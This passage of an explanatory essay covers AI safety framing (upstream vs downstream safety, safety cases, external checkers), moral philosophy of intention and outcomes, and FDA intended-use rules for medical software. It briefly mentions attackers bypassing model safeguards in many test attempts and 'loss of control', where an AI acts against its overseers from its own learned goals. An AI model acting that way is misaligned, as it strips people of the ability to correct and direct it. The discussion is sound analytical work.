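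Some proposals also try to supply the context that a model lacks. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) suggests verifying users' credentials, such as where they work, and using classifiers to sort outputs into risk categories such as advanced virology. Users would get an answer only if their credentials matched its category. The scheme is conceptual, but it could help legitimate virologists whom a cautious model refuses. It would be less effective against a virologist with bad intentions, because credentials don't show what someone will do with the answer.

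### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) name the two approaches in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use. Upstream safety assesses a general-purpose model apart from any application, for example by asking whether it could explain how to make a bomb or evade human control.

Their example of why context matters is a humanoid robot used in both a care home and a factory. In the care home, it is close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs limits on the force it can apply to them. In the factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance workers, who need a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they come near it.

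Downstream engineers traditionally looked for failures and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. Automation has led them, especially in the car industry, to study the "safety of the intended function", meaning whether a system is safe when nothing in it fails. Khlaaf's complaint about AI developers therefore also applies to some of the engineers she wants them to learn from.

Car standards allow engineers to assess a part before they know how a manufacturer will use it. One of the three researchers advised on such an assessment for a flat electric motor. Some cars might have a motor for each front wheel and one on the rear axle, while others might have motors only at the back. Covering every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

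The two fields also expect very different failure rates. A downstream target may be one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, while in some upstream tests, attackers got past a model's safeguards in tens of percent of attempts. McDermid and colleagues say that the upstream rates look very far from acceptable, but that whether they are depends on the context of use, which the upstream frameworks mostly leave out.

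Upstream tests can still support a claim of safety when a model is too weak to cause unacceptable harm in any realistic setting. *AI as systems not just models* explains why a test can bear on so many settings at once. The score that a provider reports for a model *m* is roughly the best score of any system built on it:

reported score of *m* ≈ max *φ*(*s*), over all systems *s* built on *m*

Here *φ*(*s*) is the score of system *s* on the test. If even the best system plans cyberattacks badly, the second premise matters much less, because no user or purpose would make the model dangerous in that way. However, testers can try only some of the possible systems, and someone may build a better one later. The argument also fails once a model is capable enough to score well. Evaluators then need to know about safeguards and users, although they have to judge some dangers before release because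 nobody could undo the harm.

McDermid and colleagues would combine both kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. One part would cover the general-purpose model's capabilities and safeguards, another any model trained for that application, and a third the wider system, including human oversight. The case would also include an ethical argument comparing the remaining risks with the benefits. Test results for the model would support the conclusion but would not have to establish it alone.

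Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, would go further and stop trying to align models. They treat the model as an untrusted black box and want something outside it to check what it does. If a system has a specific purpose, its builders can identify the hazards and work out how dependable it has to be. But they concede that when AI does most of a system's work, the checker will probably need AI too. McDermid and colleagues point out that models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations, so a checker could miss the errors it is meant to catch. External checking therefore reduces the need for dependable models but doesn't remove it.

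### Saying what would count as unsafe

All of these methods require someone to specify the harm they are looking for. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (Manheim, 2023) makes this a condition for calling anything safe. Engineers can test a metal rod because they know what load it must bear, for how long and at what temperatures, but a language model comes with no such specification. Manheim argues that verifying a model's safety is "meaningless" without a safety standard, ideally one for a specific application. He also considers a model unsafe if its provider releases it without stating its safe uses and checking it against a relevant standard.

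Readers objected that a rod which meets a standard would be just as strong if the standard did not exist, though using it in a car would then be foolish. Another reader wrote that it makes sense to talk about the situations in which a grizzly bear is safe, even though there is no standard for grizzly bears. Both objections distinguish between whether something is safe and whether anyone knows it is. A third objection was that the testing organisation ARC had tried and failed to make GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, do dangerous things, which was some evidence that doing so was hard, even without a standard.

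Manheim agreed that facts and knowledge differ, and narrowed the claim in his title. He argued that people cannot claim a system is safe in a specific way unless they can say what being unsafe in that way would mean. This is hard to dispute, and an informal description of the harm is enough to meet the requirement. A provider who has never said what could go wrong therefore has no basis for calling a model safe, though this does not show that an untested model is unsafe.

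Jeffrey Snover made a stronger form of the argument in March 2026, after attending an MIT workshop on designing for safety. Snover, who invented the programming tool PowerShell and is a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues in *AI Safety Is a Category Error* that systems can be safe or unsafe but components cannot. A model's mistakes do no serious harm if its only possible outputs are "hot dog" and "not hot dog", but the same model's mistakes could harm patients if it recommended diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor overseeing it.

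Snover (2026), in *Chatbots*, argued that nobody can build a safe general-purpose chatbot. Such a chatbot is meant to answer whatever the user asks, so there is no limit to the losses it might cause. A banking chatbot is manageable because engineers can block inputs and outputs unrelated to banking.

Snover goes too far in calling the general task a mathematical impossibility. An unlimited number of requests may still lead to a limited number of kinds of harm, and by Leveson's definition a safe system only has to avoid unacceptable losses. Ordinary computers have no fixed list of uses either, and most people accept the risk of having them. Snover also admits that the banking chatbot can stay on topic and still give a customer the wrong answer about a loan. His advice to engineers is better than his claim about categories. It begins with measuring how often and how a component fails, which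 for an AI component means testing the model.

### Words and priorities

Part of the dispute is about what "safe" means. Someone who calls a model safe may mean that it usually refuses harmful requests, while an engineer may take this as a promise that every use of the model is safe. *Science of Safe AI* mentions that the word can mean that generative AI doesn't make up answers or that an aircraft avoids collisions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find no consensus even on which research topics belong to AI safety.

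More exact claims would remove much of this disagreement. "The model refused nearly all the requests for malware in our test" and "This hospital can safely use the model to summarise notes that a doctor then checks" may both be true, and neither implies the other. The second also depends on whether doctors check the notes, and finding that out takes trials with users.

The other part is about where to intervene, and agreeing on a definition would not settle it. Providers already work on both models and the systems around them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes measures that the industry body's members use or are researching for each. The remaining dispute is over how much to rely on each. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the focus on models persists because it is convenient. A company could check its model before release and would be liable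 only if its safety guarantee failed. Snover sees a similar habit among engineers who wait for someone to declare a model safe before they build with it.

The balance between work on the model and work on the system around it is hardest to strike for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, where the model lacks information about a person's purpose. If the danger came from the model's own learned goals, it could appear in many deployments at once, which is a strong reason to work on the model. A 2026 conference talk named after Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* nevertheless treats loss of control as a system problem too, because other systems and processes could have prevented the disaster. Snover's limit of two permitted answers is an extreme example of such protection. An AI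 agent that can send emails and run code needs far more freedom than that to be useful, so its deployer has to depend more on how the model behaves.

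## What intentions contribute to moral judgment

Suppose two companies independently write identical programs for reading chest scans. Doctors founded one company to catch lung cancer early. The other company's founders wanted to get rich and would have gone into the gambling business if it had paid better. Similar hospitals buy the two programs and use them in the same way, so both programs find and miss the same cancers and raise the same false alarms.

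The two systems are equally safe in Leveson's sense, because their losses match patient by patient. Someone who still feels the doctors' program must be safer is probably imagining that the doctors tested it more carefully. Extra testing would matter if it had led to better software or instructions, but the example rules that out.

The difference in motive still affects what people may reasonably think of the founders. In Gibbard's *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, a tyrant spares an innocent man from torture, but only for the good publicity. The tyrant's motive leaves the man no worse off, and the tyrant has done the right thing, though he deserves little credit. Philosophers disagree about whether a bad intention can also make an otherwise acceptable act wrong.

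### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is the best-known theory on which a person's intention can affect whether an act is permissible. It holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing something good, even though they may not cause the same harm as a means to it. Thomas Aquinas, who usually gets credit for the idea, argued that people may kill an attacker if they intend to save their own lives and use no more force than they need.

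The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a 1949 version by Joseph Mangan. A person may do something that they foresee will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

1. The act itself is good, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

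The encyclopedia suggests adding a requirement that the person try to minimise the harm. Michael Walzer, who wrote about the ethics of war, argued that this can require people to accept extra risk themselves or give up some of the benefit.

The standard example compares two bomber pilots. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing the explosion will kill nearby civilians. A terror bomber sets out to kill the same number of civilians to break the enemy's will. The doctrine can permit the first raid but forbids the second, even if the deaths are equally certain. But it does not excuse every side effect. A doctor who treated kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could not defend the treatment by saying the death was unintended.

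The doctrine does not distinguish between the two scan companies, because missed cancers are a side effect for both. The greedy founders also intend accurate diagnoses, as a means to sales. The doctrine would count against a business that depends on the harm, such as an insurer that orders software to reject valid claims because each rejection saves money. Critics of AI companies often confuse wanting profit with intending harm.

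It can also be hard to say whether a harm is a means or a side effect. Suppose an app earns money from the time people spend on it, and some of them stay up half the night using it. Its designers could say that they intended the extra hours of use and only foresaw the lost sleep. But for those users, the extra hours are the hours of sleep they lost. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and according to the encyclopedia, no clear solution has emerged.

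Whether people call a result intended also depends on what they already think of the act. In the encyclopedia's example, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a worker to save a rare wildflower. Many people would say that this person intended the worker's death, but that someone who diverted the trolley to save five lives only foresaw it. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found in experiments that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring a company's motives from the harm its product does, since disapproval of the harm may be producing the judgment about motive.

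### Thomson and Scanlon on permissibility

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb an area that contains both a weapons factory and a children's hospital. If the doctrine of double effect is right, his advisers should tell him that the answer depends on whether he would aim to destroy the factory or to kill the children. Thomson found this absurd, because the pilot needs to know about the factory, the children and the war, and he would learn nothing about them by examining his own mind.

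Her other example is Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks that Alfred may surely give it to her, because she needs it to live. He would be gravely at fault for doing so with that intention, but this is a judgment about Alfred and doesn't change whether he may give it to her.

Behind the examples is a general argument:

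1. An intention matters morally only because a person would be at fault for acting on it.
2. Whether a person would be at fault for an act has no bearing on whether the act is permissible.
3. Therefore, intention has no bearing on whether an act is permissible.

Alfred's case supports the second premise, because he is at fault even though his act is permissible. Someone can also do wrong through an honest mistake and not be at fault. Defenders of double effect have more reason to dispute the first premise. They can say that intending to harm someone wrongs that person in a way that merely foreseeing the harm does not.

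T. M. Scanlon agreed with most of this in *Intention and Permissibility*, a two-part article with Jonathan Dancy, and tried to explain why double effect seems so plausible. People use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise afterwards how someone decided. If a man breaks a promise for money, a critic can say he was wrong to treat the money as a good enough reason. But the act was wrong because he had promised, and that is the answer he would have been given if he had asked beforehand why he should not do it. His aim of making a profit would not have been part of that answer.

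The same reasoning applies to a company that sells a dangerous product to make money. The danger makes the sale wrong, and the sale would be just as wrong if the company meant to give the profits to charity.

Scanlon also explains the bombing cases without mentioning what the pilots intend. In war, people may use deadly force only for a military objective, with precautions and in proportion to the objective's importance. A weapons factory is a military objective and frightened civilians are not, so a terror raid lacks the required justification. A raid on a factory that also demoralises the enemy is permissible only if it would have been permissible as a raid on the factory alone.

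Scanlon allows some exceptions. Suppose someone tells their troubles to a friend who is secretly planning to turn them into a comic novel. The friend may be wrong to let the conversation go on, because the speaker would never have confided in a person with that plan. Scanlon thinks the basic wrong is taking advantage of a false belief, and that the friend's intention matters only because the false belief was about that intention. Similarly, if a provider presented its counselling app as caring while mining the conversations for advertising, users could complain even if the advice was good.

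### Replies in defence of double effect

McMahan (2009) writes in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* that these criticisms have probably made double effect a minority view among moral philosophers, but he defends it. He argues that people who sincerely ask whether they may do something have usually not settled on a reason for doing it, so it would be odd to tell them to examine their intentions. But a terror bomber who has already made up his mind may be asking whether he may drop the bombs in order to terrorise the enemy. Thomson would agree that terrorising the enemy cannot justify killing children, and McMahan's defender of double effect concludes that the pilot may not act on that intention.

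This explains why Thomson's adviser sounds foolish, but she can still answer that the pilot should give up his reason, though not necessarily the raid. Thomson made the point with the example of a doctor who dislikes a dying patient and enjoys giving him a painkiller that will also kill him. In Scanlon's retelling, the patient should not have to wait for a doctor with better intentions to come on duty.

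McMahan's other main argument responds to the philosopher Frances Kamm, who holds that the victims of a bombing cannot object to the pilot's bad intention because it makes no difference to what happens to them. McMahan replies with an example in which an enemy is about to murder an innocent man. A bystander could prevent the murder only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of the bystander's bones. This injury is serious enough that the bystander is morally permitted to let the man die. Instead, the bystander accepts the broken bones and shoots the innocent man, so that his organs will be in good condition for transplants.

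The victim would have died at the same moment anyway, so by Kamm's reasoning he seems to have no complaint. Yet most people would think the bystander had no right to kill him. If they are right, facts about what an agent does can make an act wrong even when the act leaves the victim no worse off, and intention might be one of those facts. McMahan's example removes an objection to double effect, but it doesn't show the doctrine is true, because killing and letting die differ in more than intention.

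Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, gives a reason to think that intentions matter to moral judgment. He argues that when people deliberately involve others in a plan that will harm them, they presume that those others are available for their purposes, which is an insult in addition to the harm. This applies even if the harm itself is unintended, so it would count against an app that keeps people awake, because its designers deliberately act on users to profit from their time.

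*Degrees of Double Effect* (Wedgwood, 2009) defends a milder doctrine without absolute prohibitions. Wedgwood argues that, other things being equal, it is worse to bring about something bad by carrying out an intention to do so than to bring it about while only foreseeing it. He thinks Thomson's and Scanlon's objections all misinterpret the doctrine. His version can avoid the objection about Alfred's medicine, since Alfred intends a death but causes a recovery, leaving no bad consequence for his intention to make worse. Thomson's pilot remains a problem, because the pilot's intention is still one of the considerations that bear on the raid.

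For a few acts, the intention is part of what the act is. In *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer, 2010), a person reveals someone's failure in a talent contest to their friends purely to humiliate them. Lillehammer argues that calling this deliberate humiliation is enough to explain why it is wrong, and that Scanlon has no good reason to look for a deeper explanation. This seems right about humiliation, and probably about some kinds of deliberate discrimination. The argument has less force when an AI system misses a tumour, because the miss is just as bad for the patient whatever anyone intended.

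Philosophers have not settled this dispute, and *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Moschella, 2023) is a recent defense of the doctrine. But the dispute is about which acts are permissible, so even if Quinn and Wedgwood are right, the two scan programs do the same amount of harm.

### Intentions as evidence

Intentions can bear on safety indirectly, because they help to predict what people will do next. Scanlon accepted this in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), where, as Lillehammer explains, he gives intentions "predictive significance". If someone breaks a promise to hurt a friend, the friend has reason to expect more harm later.

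The two scan companies show how much this could matter. Suppose each program has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault that would start to harm 50 patients a month once it appeared. The doctors' company would withdraw its program within a month. The other would deny the problem and keep selling for a year. The expected number of patients harmed is then:

- for the doctors' company, 0.1 × 50 × 1 = 5;
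- for the other company, 0.1 × 50 × 12 = 60.

Even if two programs are identical on the day of purchase, a hospital would be much wiser to depend on the one whose provider cares about more than its costs. Motives can also be evidence about what a product is like now. Buyers seldom know that two products are identical, and a provider that cares only about its costs is more likely to have skipped checks that outsiders wouldn't notice were missing.

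This evidence has limits because companies have every reason to profess good intentions, and sincere founders may be slow to believe that a product meant to help people is hurting them. A company's response the last time something went wrong is usually better evidence than its mission statement. Meta took down the Galactica demo within days, and UnitedHealth defended its cost model but helped test a less biased label.

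Motives also predict less when someone else controls the response to a fault. If a contract let the hospital switch off either program as soon as it found a fault, the gap between 5 and 60 would mostly disappear. Good intentions therefore matter most where outsiders have little power to detect or stop harm.

### Actual, expected and foreseeable effects

Judging by effects instead of intentions leaves open which effects to count. There are three main candidates:

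- **Actual effects** are the differences that an act or a system really makes.
- **Expected effects** are the possible effects weighted by their probabilities, given the evidence available at the time.
- **Foreseeable effects** are those that someone in the designer's position could have predicted with reasonable care, whether or not the designer did. Courts use a related test in deciding liability.

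In ethics, the actual-effects standard belongs to objective consequentialism. In its standard form, as Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, puts it, the right action is the one with the best consequences. The expected-effects standard instead ranks actions by

*EV*(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o*) × *v*(*o*), over all possible outcomes *o* of action *a*

where *p*(*o*) is the probability of an outcome if one does *a*, and *v*(*o*) is how good that outcome would be.

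The best-known case for preferring expected effects comes from Frank Jackson's *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). A doctor has to choose one of three drugs to treat a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which.

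Suppose that giving no treatment is worth 0, partial relief 80, a complete cure 100 and death −1,000, and that B and C are equally likely to be the cure.

| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 100 | −1,000 | −450 |
| C | −1,000 | 100 | −450 |

The doctor should obviously prescribe A. Yet in every case either B or C would do better, so the doctor knows in advance that A is the wrong choice by the actual-effects standard. A doctor aiming for the best actual result would have to guess between B and C, with an even chance of killing the patient.

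The argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A has the higher expected value whenever the worse result of guessing is worth less than 60, and death from treating a rash is clearly worth less than that. With the values in the table, the doctor would have to be more than 98% sure that B was the cure before prescribing it. A test that identified the cure would raise the expected value from 80 to 100, so it would be worth up to 20 points. For the same reason, designers who don't know which of several versions of an AI system will hurt people have reason to test them before release.

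An objective consequentialist can reply that B or C really was the right choice, but that the doctor was sensible and blameless in choosing A. Some philosophers defend utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, in this way. Feldman describes them as keeping the original principle and adding a separate decision procedure based on expected utility. He doubts that either adding this procedure or replacing the principle answers the complaint that utilitarianism is impractical. Calculating expected values is easy with three drugs, but the designers of a general-purpose chatbot would need a probability and a value for every way people might use it.

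Another weakness of expected effects as a standard for blame is that they depend on the evidence someone has. A doctor who never read the drug labels would have no evidence that B or C could kill, so all three drugs might look equally good. The foreseeable-effects standard closes this loophole because it is based on what the doctor would have known after taking reasonable care.

### Moral luck and outcome bias

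Judging people by actual effects also makes their moral standing depend on chance. Suppose two teams write software that calculates drug doses, and both skip the same safety test to meet a deadline. One team's customer has a pharmacist who checks every dose, but the other team's customer does not, and one of its patients dies. The teams made the same choice with the same information, but most people would blame the second team more.

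The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines moral luck as occurring when someone is correctly judged morally for something even though a significant part of it was beyond their control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made the problem famous in two articles in the 1970s. Most people accept that it is unfair to judge anyone for things outside their control, but they also judge a fatal mistake more harshly than the same mistake when it happens to kill no one, and these two views are hard to reconcile.

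Separating blame from repair resolves part of the conflict. The two teams were equally careless, so they deserve equal blame for skipping the test. Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own and feels, as he should, something a bystander would not. Only the second team's carelessness led to a death, so it may also owe the bereaved family an explanation, an apology and perhaps money.

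Psychologists have found that outcomes affect how people judge a decision even when they are asked only how well it was made. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The doctor decided to operate, and the man lived in one version and died in the other.

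The students rated each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), with instructions to judge the thinking behind it. These were the average ratings for the surgery cases:

| Operation and who decided | Success | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Heart, doctor | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart, patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver, doctor | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver, patient | 1.05 | 0.35 |

The risk was the same in both versions, so the result was not evidence of how good the decision was. Even if the longer life expectancy applied only to survivors, the man could expect 13.8 more years with the heart operation (92% of 15) and 10 without it. Across all the matched pairs, the students rated decisions that turned out well 0.70 points higher on average. They gave both versions the same rating in 46.4% of pairs and favoured the success in 44.3%, so the bias was common but far from universal.

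The sample of twenty students was small, and each student saw both versions, so some remembered and repeated their earlier answers. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people recruited online, had each person rate only one version, and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

Hindsight bias makes the foreseeable-effects standard harder to apply. In Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, people who knew how a story ended thought the ending had been more predictable than people who didn't know it did. Investigators who know that a chatbot gave a fatal answer are therefore likely to overestimate how easily its designers could have foreseen it. They would do better to rely on the evidence the designers had at the time, such as test results and complaints.

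Outcomes still matter in judging decisions. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is reasonable evidence of a bad decision when an outsider does not know what the decision-maker knew. It makes sense to open an inquiry after a space shuttle accident, even though it may find that nobody decided badly. Outcomes can also correct probability estimates when someone faces a series of similar decisions, as happens with most AI systems. If a provider expects a triage tool to miss 1% of urgent cases, fifty misses in a thousand such cases would show that the estimate was wrong, though a single miss would be little evidence against it.

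### Matching the standard to the question

A hospital deciding whether to keep a system should therefore start from its actual effects, which are the best available evidence of what the system will keep doing if nothing changes. The hospital can switch it off without first finding anyone at fault. By the same reasoning, it can keep a tool that works well even if careless or greedy people made it, just as Alfred's wife should get her medicine. Before release there are no actual effects to examine, so a provider has to rely on expected ones, as Jackson's doctor did.

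Blame for unintended harm depends on what was foreseeable, which is hard to judge for the hospital algorithm. UnitedHealth later confirmed the racial bias in its own records, so it apparently had the data to find the bias earlier. But checking how accurately the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem, and the actuaries who evaluated such tools also judged them by cost. The developers were careless if a reasonable developer at the time would have compared how sick Black and White patients with equal scores were. Now that the findings are published, that comparison is an obvious one to make, so a developer who uses spending to measure need without making it has much less excuse.

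## Intended use in medical device law

Under US law, whether a product is a medical device depends on what it is intended to do. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can apply its device rules only to products that fit a definition in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. *General Wellness* (2026), an FDA guidance document, quotes the definition. An instrument, machine or similar article is a device if it is "intended for use" in diagnosing a disease or other condition, or in preventing, relieving, treating or curing a disease. It is also a device if it is intended to affect the structure or any function of the body.

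Device providers generally have to register with the FDA, follow its rules on manufacturing and labelling, and report certain injuries and malfunctions. Many also need the agency's permission before selling a device. A provider whose software is not a device has none of these duties, even if the software could hurt just as many people.

Intended use also affects which directions a device's label must include. Under eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use*, directions are adequate if a layperson can follow them to use the device safely for its intended purposes. If those purposes change, the directions may have to change too.

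Intended use also matters in other areas of law. The legal scholar C. T. Robertson, whom the FDA quotes in the Federal Register (2021), points out that aviation regulators have no authority over a car unless someone intends it for flight.

### Objective intent

The FDA defines intended use in section 801.4 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government publishes online as eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*. The term refers to the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling, or of their representatives. Three kinds of evidence can show it:

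- what these people express, including labels, advertising, and spoken or written statements;
- the product's design or composition;
- the circumstances of its distribution, such as a use that the firm knows about but does not label or advertise.

Establishing a product's intended use does not require discovering what the firm privately hoped. At a trial over synthetic drugs sold by a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, the judge told the jury that intended use is what a reasonable person would conclude from all the relevant information. The shop had labelled its products as incense and bath salts, "not for human consumption", but the defendants knew that customers were taking them as drugs. The jury convicted the defendants. The FDA's intended-use rules for drugs and devices are almost identical, so the agency cites cases about both.

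The Federal Register contains many other examples, such as the name "CardioCalm", which implies a use for the heart. A stent's size may suit another use instead of the stated one. In a 1992 case in Puerto Rico, a manufacturer denied that it intended its gloves for medical procedures. Its only customer, the US government, bought them only for medical use, and the court ruled that they were devices. Claims matter most when a product does little to the body. Honey becomes a drug if the seller promotes it as a cure for various diseases, but a powerful substance can be a drug without any claims from the seller.

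Software can also contain functions that its provider has not yet offered. The FDA may leave a function out of its review if the provider has locked it, but the provider must obtain any required authorisation before unlocking it.

Objective intent is therefore a compromise between the theory that a tool's function is whatever its maker intended and Beer's slogan that a system's purpose is what it does. Customers' behaviour can help prove a purpose, but a harmful result does not count as a purpose if nobody sought or expected it.

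### What a firm knows about off-label use

Off-label use means using an authorised medical product for a purpose its authorisation does not cover. Doctors may lawfully do this when they judge that it will help a patient. The FDA generally does not interfere, and Congress has written that policy into law for devices. But companies that sell these products often learn of such uses, and for years the regulation seemed to put them at legal risk for knowing.

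*The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (Shapiro, 2021) quotes the sentence at issue, which said that if a manufacturer knew, or had notice, that people would use its device for a purpose other than the one it was offered for, it had to provide adequate labelling for that use. Read literally, the sentence could require a company to seek authorisation for a new use just because it knew about a lawful medical practice.

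In September 2015, the FDA proposed to delete the sentence. The final rule of January 2017 instead kept the duty in a revised form, for cases where "the totality of the evidence" showed that a manufacturer objectively intended the new use. Industry groups petitioned against the rule in February, arguing that it created a new legal standard without fair notice. The FDA postponed the change to March 2017, then to March 2018, then indefinitely, so it never took effect. The agency proposed a new rule in September 2020 and adopted it almost unchanged on 2 August 2021. That rule took effect in September 2021.

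The 2021 rule deleted the old sentence and added a protection. The FDA will not regard a firm as intending an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing or using its device in that way. The protection has three limits:

- **The product must already be lawfully on the market for at least one medical use.** The FDA may have approved, cleared or otherwise authorised it, or its type may be exempt from premarket notification. Products sold only for non-medical purposes get no protection.
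- **The users must be health care providers.** The text does not mention consumers who find new uses for themselves.
- **Knowledge alone is not enough, but it still counts.** The FDA can combine it with other evidence.

Industry objected most to the third limit. One commenter wanted the FDA to delete "solely", because the word implies that a company's knowledge of off-label use could help to prove intent. Another wanted knowledge to count only if the off-label use was widespread and the company's promotion was a primary reason for it. The agency refused both requests and said it did not need to show direct promotion. But it also said that knowledge plus communications its guidance already permits, which can include sharing journal articles, would not be enough on their own to prove intent. Shapiro thinks the FDA is unlikely to bring a case without significant unlawful promotion as well. If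 so, the dispute is mainly about whether companies should have to rely on the agency's restraint.

They also disagree about the phrase "design or composition", which the 2021 rule added. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) argues that the addition expands the legal definitions. The FDA replies that it has always considered design, and has cases to support that. In 1994, an appeals court classified a pet-food additive as a drug largely because of how one of its ingredients acted on bacteria in the animals' bodies.

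Shapiro's objection is harder to answer. When the FDA reviews certain devices before sale, the statute requires it to judge their intended use from the proposed labelling. If the design suggests a harmful off-label use, the agency can require a warning on the label, but it can't require the company to get authorisation for that use. Shapiro argues that the FDA would be making an "end run" around this limit if it cleared a design and later used that design as evidence of an unlawful purpose. When a commenter raised the provision, the FDA said the issue was beyond the scope of the rulemaking.

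### Decision support for doctors

In December 2016, Congress narrowed the definition of a device. The 21st Century Cures Act excluded five categories of software, including some clinical decision support, which helps health professionals make decisions about patients. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four conditions, and software must meet all of them to qualify:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test on a sample such as blood, or a pattern or signal from a system such as an electrocardiogram (ECG).
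2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The fourth condition comes closest to testing how people use the software, but it still refers to intention. The software does not automatically become a device when a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading it. Congress did provide one exception that depends on effects. The health secretary can bring excluded software back under the device rules by finding, after public notice and comment, that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

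On 6 January 2026, the FDA issued new guidance on how it interprets these conditions, and reissued it later that month. The conditions did not change. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options failed the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that this seemed to force developers to list alternatives even when only one choice made medical sense. Such software still fails the condition, but the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

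The FDA said at its March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that it will not enforce the rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device, because the doctor may have no time to check its reasoning. The FDA worries about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which gets worse in emergencies. Similarly, software may turn a radiologist's written findings into a proposed report with a diagnosis, but it becomes a regulated device if it analyses the scan itself.

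The National Law Review noted that the FDA had defended some of the stricter positions only a year earlier, when it rejected a petition against them. The more relaxed policy is also easy to reverse. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency can withdraw a promise not to enforce a rule more easily than it could undo a reinterpretation of the statute. Covington adds that the FDA did not say how to decide when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". The agency had announced the guidance as being about AI, but the document did not discuss AI directly. It also left out tools for consumers, including health chatbots, which the FDA took up in a discussion paper that August.

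### The WHOOP letter

The Cures Act also excluded software whose intended use is to support a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. The FDA has a separate policy of not enforcing device requirements against low-risk wellness products, even if some of them are technically devices. Its dispute with WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, tested how far a provider could rely on calling its product a wellness product.

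WHOOP's Blood Pressure Insights gave users a daily estimate of their systolic and diastolic blood pressure. The company told the FDA that the feature was for wellness and so was not a medical device. The FDA disagreed in a warning letter of 14 July 2025, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025). It argued that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, whatever the company says the estimate is for. As further evidence, it cited the feature's gauge, which had green, yellow and orange zones, and WHOOP's promise of "medical-grade" insights. WHOOP had added disclaimers, but the FDA found them insufficient and said that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

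In the letter, the FDA also warned that someone with high blood pressure might get a falsely low reading and stop worrying. If a doctor then measured a high value, both of them might put it down to nerves at the clinic. Since hypertension often has no symptoms, the person could go untreated until they had a stroke or heart attack. The FDA was arguing from the kind of function the feature performed. It did not say that WHOOP's readings were inaccurate, and the violation was selling the feature without authorisation.

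WHOOP refused to switch the feature off, as Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August. The FDA's warning also contrasted with the message from the health secretary, who oversees the agency. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) reports that less than a month before the FDA's letter, he told a congressional committee that he would like all Americans to use wearables. The article includes WHOOP's bands among its examples of wearables.

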